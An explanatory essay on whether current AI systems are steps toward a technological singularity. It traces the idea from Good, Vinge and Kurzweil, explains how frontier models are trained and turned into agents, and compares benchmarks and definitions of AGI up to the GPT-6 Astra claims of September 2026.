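# Are current AI systems steps toward a technological singularity? How to judge them against AGI benchmarks

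## What today's AI systems, AGI and the singularity are

A technological singularity is a period in which AI-driven change becomes too fast and too deep for people to predict or steer. The usual account of how one could happen starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the broad range of cognitive tasks. AGI could take over the work of building better AI, its successors could do that work even better, and human researchers would soon be unable to follow. This process would end in superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people, or than large organisations of people, across most cognitive tasks.

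Some people regard today's AI systems as early steps along this path. Older programs gave little reason to think so. A chess engine, for example, is narrow AI, a system for one task or a small family of tasks, and nobody expects it to design a more capable successor. The systems people now have in mind are much broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code and operating a computer. A system can do many kinds of task without matching people at them, so general-purpose AI may still be far from AGI.

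### How developers make a frontier model and turn it into an agent

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. It is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values. These values are learned in training rather than written by hand. Training has two broad stages.

In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict what comes next in a vast quantity of text, often along with images. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's values slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Over many predictions, the network picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, lists its training data as public information from the internet, public and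 private datasets, and synthetic data (data generated by other models).

A network that predicts text well is not yet very useful as an assistant, because it may continue a question with more questions. Developers address this with post-training, typically by training the model on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes a computer can do the grading, for instance by running code to see whether it works. Developers can then repeat this on a huge scale without human graders, which is probably one reason models have improved so much in mathematics and software.

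Until about 2025, most progress came from pretraining larger models on more data with more computing power. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

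A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To make it act, developers put it inside a harness, which is software that sets the model's tools, its memory between steps and its limits. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a file editor. The model requests a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or money. A model that works over many steps and responds to the results is an agent.

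Agents can now handle large jobs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, cites Bun, a software project of some 500,000 lines that AI helped move from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The harness controls what a model can access and retain, so the same model may do well in one harness and badly in another. A test of an agent therefore always measures the model and the harness together.

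The tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A score of 80 per cent means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on who those people were, since specialists will score much higher than passers-by.

Benchmarks also become less useful through saturation, when top systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. For example, Anthropic tested how well a version of its September model without safeguards could run a political or commercial influence campaign. The score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

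### Three ideas that share one word

The word "singularity" was used in discussions of technology before anyone tied it to machine intelligence. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technological change. This change seemed to them to be approaching a singularity, after which human affairs could not continue as before. As far as the anecdote shows, they had no particular mechanism in mind.

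In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but his guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks much better today.

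For the explosion to happen, the design step has to repeat, with each machine building a better one. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this implicit. This repeating process is called recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI contributes to making more capable AI, with or without human help.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, established the word "singularity" in this debate. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, allowed for several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", because people cannot anticipate what minds better than their own will do. He thought speed alone would not have this effect, and doubted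 that a dog's mind run very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed it considerably. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) started from the history of technology as a whole and argued that its rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil attributes this acceleration to what he calls the law of accelerating returns: each advance in information technology makes the next stage easier to design. When *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) was published, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. In that book, Kurzweil defines the singularity as the merger of people with AI through technology that extends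 the brain. He expects people's minds to improve quickly enough for them to adapt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that these are three different claims. He called them the event horizon (Vinge), the intelligence explosion (Good) and accelerating change (Kurzweil). Modest versions of the claims support one another, but strong versions conflict. If technology follows a smooth exponential curve, people can forecast it decades ahead, which the event horizon rules out. If machines start to do the research at machine speed, progress should rise faster than that curve.

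A steady exponential trend in AI progress, however steep, is what accelerating change predicts, and it is not evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. In an explosion, the growth rate would have to rise because of AI's own contribution to research. The event horizon is harder to test. Forecasts may fail because minds greater than the forecasters' are at work, but they have often failed for more ordinary reasons.

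In the stricter mathematical sense, a finite-time singularity is growth whose formula reaches infinity at a definite date. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives an example in which AI designers take two years to double their own speed. Working twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after that, and the infinite series of doublings ends within four years. Physical limits would stop the real process long before then. Kurzweil calls the word a metaphor and expects no infinite rates of change, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in literal infinity. A singularity in the ordinary sense requires only very rapid growth that lasts long enough.

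### Chalmers's version of the argument

Good states his argument in a few sentences, and it is hard to see from them where it might go wrong. The philosopher Chalmers rewrote it as a series of premises so that opponents would have to choose one to deny. In his version, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that superintelligence, which is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to prevent it.

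Chalmers supports the opening premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He also argues that if developers reach human-level AI by a method they can easily improve, they can go beyond human level by improving that method. He thinks machine learning is likely to be such a method.

The step to superintelligence is the most open to challenge. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could be false because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not much better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain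 in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every system builds a better one, but the compounded gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, so there is no intelligence explosion.

### The claim as a chain of four links

Chalmers began with AI that did not yet exist. The claim that present systems are steps toward a singularity has to start earlier, and it comes apart into four links:

1. Current systems are becoming general.
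2. The trend reaches AGI.
3. AGI takes over AI research.
4. The resulting loop accelerates enough to deserve the name singularity.

The chain is less likely than it sounds when told as a story. If each of its four links has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance.

AI systems could keep becoming more general without reaching AGI. The evidence that they are becoming more general is the range of tasks one system can do, including tasks unlike those in its training. That evidence is strong but uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results tend to overstate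 how useful systems are in practice.

Determining whether the trend goes all the way requires repeated measurements over time against a threshold fixed in advance. Data on computing power alone can't settle the question. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year, but they say this could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability, depending on how quickly returns diminish.

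AGI could also arrive without taking over AI research, depending largely on how AGI is defined. Some people would count a system on a par with the average adult as AGI, but the average adult cannot do frontier AI research. Even a system that could do the research might cost more than the researchers it replaced, have to wait for scarce computing power to run its experiments, or be subject to a legal or company rule that keeps people in charge. In 1993, Vinge described a broadly similar future in which people fail to automate the complex work of design, hardware stops improving, and the runaway never starts.

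Evidence on this link comes from measuring how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of the work still needs people. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model was well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but outside testing by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, was consistent with its judgment. The assessment also covers only one model at one date, and AI models are soon outdated.

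If AI takes over AI research, progress might jump to several times its former speed and stay there, or it might speed up for a while and then slow as the remaining ideas become harder to find. Ord counts both outcomes as recursive self-improvement, so a laboratory could truthfully announce that its AI was improving itself even if no intelligence explosion was under way. Software may also improve faster than everything else. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, separates improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. It predicts that automation will reach software first and chip production last, with new factories causing the longest delays.

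This last link depends on how much research effort each further improvement requires compared with how much additional effort it supplies, and on how long one full turn of the loop takes. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and nobody knows at what point friction will slow this automation.

Chalmers notes that the loop does not strictly need a system with human-level general intelligence, only one with some ability that helps to create more of the same ability. Programming is a plausible candidate. A system that was superb at writing and testing AI software could start the loop even if it were poor at much else. Evidence that current systems fall short of AGI is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than against the usual route to one.

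## Deciding whether a system is narrow or general

People who call a system narrow or general often confuse how many kinds of task it handles with how well it does each one. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), whereas the first large language models (networks trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate.

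*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) arranges the two properties in a grid. The two columns give breadth, and the rows give the level of performance. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help. The examples below are from the paper, and the general column reflects the state of AI in 2023.

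| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None yet |
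| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, so the bar is higher than it sounds. Competent performance at AI research, for example, would mean matching the median AI researcher. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a later DeepMind framework, uses a broad sample of adults with a secondary education. On specialist tasks, the 50th percentile of that group is a much easier target.

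A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it, and may far exceed that level on some. Testers can show that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it qualifies is much harder, because testers need a broad set of tasks and must keep adding new ones. Morris and colleagues did not supply such a set or specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Two careful people could therefore put the same system in different cells.

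The grid also measures breadth much more crudely than performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several degrees of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their objection as being that the grid treats generality as all-or-nothing. This seems fair, since a program that plays only chess and one that plays every board game would both count as narrow.

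### Placing five systems

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could only play chess, so it is clearly narrow, but sources disagree about its performance level. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists it among systems that ostensibly outperform all humans, while Morris and colleagues put it one level lower, at Exceptional. The lower level looks right, because Kasparov won one of the six games and drew three, and such a narrow win in a short match is weak evidence that Deep Blue was better than every human.

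AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. It beat chess software that was already stronger than any person, so it clearly rates as Superhuman. It is narrow because it only plays board games.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Morris and colleagues class it as Superhuman because it does this better than the world's top scientists. It counts as narrow, however valuable it is to biology, because it can't choose which protein to study next or write up the result.

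A self-driving system has to see, predict what other people will do and plan a route around them, but it is still narrow because all of this serves one job. Morris and colleagues think a car that could drive itself anywhere would probably be Exceptional or Superhuman. The car industry calls such a car "Level 5", but its scale measures automation, not skill. Existing driverless taxis operate only in certain areas. Their level should depend on how their crash record compares with that of skilled drivers in the same conditions, and perhaps with that of drivers who have modern safety aids, since the taxis would replace those drivers.

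Current frontier models are general, because each can write, translate, program and answer questions on most academic subjects. Their level of performance is harder to settle. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models "Emerging AGI". The label is a little misleading, because they also say that many earlier ideas of AGI correspond best to the next level up, Competent.

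Mathematics has since become a strength. A Google DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and he thought it lacked a creative spark. But Goertzel is an experienced AI researcher, so a system that can match him on the work he gives it is probably at least Competent at that work.

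The remaining doubts are about consistency and learning. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI systems were still very good at some things and very poor at others. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he also wanted models to keep learning from experience after release, instead of being "kind of frozen" as they are now. This matters because the general column includes learning new skills. A model can pick up a skill from instructions and examples during a session, but it usually loses that skill by the next one unless the harness saves notes for it. A frontier model in late 2026 is probably Competent or better on most tasks that people do in text or code, but whether it is Competent overall depends on how much weight lasting learning gets.

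### Systems that straddle the columns

AlphaZero's learning method is broader than any of the systems it produced. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, and the chess network cannot play Go. Each trained system should be placed on the grid separately, so AlphaZero counts as three narrow systems. The method is also limited because it needs exact rules to generate its practice games, and few jobs come with exact rules. A system that could read the rules of any new game and train itself to play would be learning new skills, though still only within games.

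Companies often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on examples from one job, such as sorting insurance claims. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone deploys it that way, so evaluators can test the fine-tuned model on unrelated tasks. If it can still write essays and fix code, it is general, even though its job is narrow. If the extra training has ruined those abilities, it has become narrow. Sometimes the model keeps its abilities but the software around it blocks everything except insurance claims. The product is then narrow even though the model is general, and people who argue about whether the system is general should say which one they mean.

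A general model may also call narrow tools. If it passes chess positions to a chess engine, the combination plays superhuman chess. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because testing the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software and tools around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search if the system can look the events up. At the very least, they say, people in the human baseline should have the same tools.

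Tools can raise a system's performance on particular tasks, but having many tools doesn't make a system general. A program that sent every request to one of a hundred narrow tools would fail on any request that none of them fitted. Testers can check for this by setting a task for which the system has no ready-made tool, which a general model can often do by writing a small program. Testers should also check that no person is doing part of the work. Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks, is in the general column at Level 0 because it is very broad but not AI.

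### Where the terms came from

Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation. It did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain. Gubrud worried that a war machine able to run itself would act without delay or resistance. The paper also discussed Vinge's singularity, so the two ideas appeared together from the start.

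The term caught on only after others reinvented it. In 2001 or 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and helped create the grid, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper.

Kurzweil was then contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", which he defined in 2005 as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. Goertzel explains in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he disliked "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Its usual opposite, "weak AI", also seemed to him an unfair name for a program as good at chess as Deep Blue. "Narrow" is still used, but more loosely. Kurzweil's definition required at least human-level performance, whereas on the grid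 a mediocre voice assistant also counts as narrow.

The new term was partly a protest against narrow AI projects. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had moved away from the goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, thinks it unfairly belittled other researchers, and points out that many narrow projects later helped the field advance. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea of general intelligence altogether, arguing that different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. Goertzel accepts that no real system will ever be totally general. This isn't a serious problem for the grid, which only requires some systems to be more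 general than others.

### When a task stops counting as intelligence

Chess used to be a proxy for thinking, but it lost much of that status after Deep Blue won. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the existing definition. Researchers call this the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives a more recent example: in 2025 GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, but the result barely made the news.

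Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that by reasonable standards AI systems are already generally intelligent. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires adequate conversation, and the next requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They think frontier models meet both. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve either. Chen and colleagues also dismiss "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" as dogmatic scepticism.

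Some changes of test are justified, however. People who play chess well use abilities that are useful elsewhere, so chess looked like a reasonable proxy for general ability. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it couldn't do anything else. This showed that a machine could play chess well without general ability, so it was right to drop the test. Morris and colleagues reject the Turing test for a similar reason, because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

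A critic who changes the test should explain how a system could pass the old one without having the ability that people took it to measure. The critic's case is stronger if the new requirement was proposed before systems passed the old test, and if the critic says in advance what would count as a pass. The demand for lasting learning meets these standards fairly well. Goertzel and Pennachin's book already described AGI as able to learn to solve problems that it didn't know about when it was created. Hassabis's demand for "true creativity" is harder to assess. He explains that it includes asking the right questions as well as answering them, but without an agreed threshold, people could withhold the AGI label forever.

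Definitions of AGI have also become less demanding. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to most of the economically valuable tasks that people do at a computer. Anyone who says that AI has reached AGI should therefore specify which definition they are using.

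### Two objections to calling language models general

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text learns form but not meaning. Form is the words themselves, and meaning is the connection between the words and what a speaker intends to convey. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered the things these words refer to.

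One possible reply is that predicting the next word is a special task, because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, made this argument to Musser. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already claimed that language models were AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Current models also differ from the octopus in that many train on images, and an agent that runs its own code gets feedback on whether the code works.

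The octopus story implies that a language model should fail when a problem has no close precedent in its training text. The olympiad result counts against this, since the competition sets new problems every year. Fluent writing alone is weaker evidence. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, so the two are separate abilities in humans. Agüera y Arcas thinks they are not cleanly separate in language models, but that needs testing.

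The grid measures what a system can do, which is what matters for the claim that AI will take over AI research. A model that reliably produced better AI designs would speed up the research whether or not it understood them. Bender could still be right that models don't understand what they write. One critic of Chen and colleagues objects that outputs cannot settle that question, because engineers designed these models and know that they work by statistical prediction.

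Mitchell objects that nobody can cleanly separate cognitive skill from physical and social skill. People learn to think by living in a body and dealing with other people, and much of the knowledge they use in desk work comes from that experience. This affects how to interpret a test score. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam does not cover, but Mitchell warns that a machine with a similar score may not be able to do them.

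Morris and colleagues accept part of this. They say that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI, and they allow that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks. If so, models without bodies should keep failing at those tasks, and good cognitive tests would reveal those failures without a robot. Their proposed benchmark would also cover social skill, including interpersonal intelligence and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others think and want.

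The objection is stronger against existing tests. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks for social cognition, learning, attention and metacognition. A model can therefore look more general than it is because testers have mostly measured the skills that are easiest to score.

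## Choosing a definition of AGI before looking at scores

The skills a test should cover depend on the definition of AGI, and definitions differ so much that the same system can meet one and fail another. Musser notes that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lacks essential abilities by others. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks mastering language is enough, counted the language models of 2023 as AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to have read far less than a person and still learn and reason better, so a model trained on most of the internet could do every task people set it and still not meet his standard.

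Someone who looks at the scores first can choose whichever definition gives the answer they want. Money may also be at stake. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), reaching AGI once had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but a fixed term has since replaced that trigger. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

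A good definition lets two people who disagree about AI agree in advance on what would count as a pass. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which is too vague for this purpose. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase doesn't specify which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions or with what tools.

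### Universal intelligence

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a maze or a board game. Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

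- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $\mu$ is one of them.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. Simple environments have short programs.
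- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 10 and 20 bits long. The environments then have weights of 1/1,024 and roughly 1/1,000,000, so the same reward counts about a thousand times as much in the simpler one. The agent's intelligence is the sum of these weighted rewards over all environments.

The formula applies to any agent, whether or not it has a body or resembles a person. It also sensibly gives a narrow system such as a chess engine a very low score, even if it plays chess at a superhuman level, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments.

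The formula has no pass mark, however. Nobody can calculate a typical person's score to use as one, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Scores also depend on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can put even a very simple agent near the top of the scale. The formula also ignores computing time, so an agent that needed a billion years for each move would score no lower for it.

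Researchers have tried to turn the idea into a test they can run. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mentions one by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that automatically generates interactive environments and allows for agents of different speeds. A test like this can rank agents, but someone still has to decide which score amounts to AGI.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

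François Chollet, who created the ARC family of benchmarks, thinks skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it with enough training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks ...". Priors are what the system knows before it starts, experience is the practice it gets, and generalization difficulty is how far the new tasks differ from those it has already seen.

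For example, a person might learn to play a new board game reasonably well in an evening, while a program needs a million practice games to reach the same level. They now have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the person is more intelligent if both started with similar knowledge.

Chollet's definition gives a scale but no threshold for AGI. The natural threshold would be the ability to learn any task people can learn, with about as little practice. Evaluators would then have to decide how to count whatever prepared the model or the person before the test. A frontier model has read far more than any person, but the human brain evolved over a very long time, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

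A model could rate low under this definition and still speed up AI research. But research constantly produces problems with no close precedent, so a system that can't learn efficiently might get stuck on the most important parts.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test a system against this definition, evaluators would list the work people do for pay, have the system do it without supervision, and compare its results with those of people in the same jobs.

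Anyone using the charter's definition would first have to settle several points it leaves open. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. The charter also doesn't say whether manual work counts. If manual work does count, a system without a robot body might fail however good it is at computer work. The charter also requires autonomy, so it matters how much supervision a system needs. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It did the job, but he had to watch over it for three hours, he told Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

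The main advantage of the charter's definition is that it concerns real work, so a system can't pass just by doing well in exams. A pass would be weak evidence that the system can do AI research, though, since that is only one job among many.

Johnson objects that the definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She also thinks it neglects care and ethical judgement. In NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, Chollet complains that people who define AGI as the automation of routine tasks have described an assembly line rather than intelligence.

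The threshold can also change while AI capabilities stay the same. Once software does a job cheaply, people pay less for that job, so work that still needs people makes up a larger share of economic value. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their weights at a stated date.

### Minimal and full AGI

Legg now defines AGI by comparison with people. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

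In Legg's proposed test, a system must first pass a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months searching for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and it passes only if they find none.

The search is the best feature of this proposal because developers can train a system to do well on a fixed set of tasks, but they can't easily prepare it for whatever a hostile team might think of. However, the result depends heavily on what counts as a typical task, and people also have weak points, such as optical illusions. Outside teams also rarely get full access to a commercial model.

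### Ten tasks, of which AI must do eight

The most concrete definition is a bet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, made it in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success at eight of these ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarize it accurately without spoilers.
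2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by talking to a non-expert.
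7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide the bet. They may allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on robotics. They later narrowed the last task to 20 papers that build on mathematics already in computer-checked libraries, and the system must convert all 20 successfully.

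The strength of this list is that a sceptic and an optimist agreed on it before anyone knew how the models of 2026 would perform. But the bar is very high. Marcus and Brundage say that four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts, and four test the most proficient people. A system that did all six tasks in the lower two groups would still need two from the top group. One commenter on the bet objected that tasks 7 to 9 come close to superintelligence. That seems right, since few people could do even one of them. The judges would also need to agree on what "Oscar-calibre" means.

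### Older practical tests

Several older proposals set one practical challenge instead of measuring abilities across many tasks.

| Test | What the machine must do | Where it stands now |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Alan Turing, 1950) | Exchange text with a judge who cannot tell it from a person | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, but few researchers treat this as proof of AGI |
| Coffee test (often attributed to Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple) | Enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee | Open; a language model could attempt it only with a robot body |
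| Employment test (Nils Nilsson, 2005) | Do the jobs that people ordinarily do | Open; current benchmarks mostly cover tasks taken from jobs, not whole jobs |

Nilsson's employment test resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but it requires machines only to do jobs acceptably, not to outperform humans. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do, which avoids an argument about whether a system has crossed a single threshold.

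### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also suggested that people might look back on this model as the point when AGI was created. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

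Brockman was vaguer elsewhere. Before the release, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

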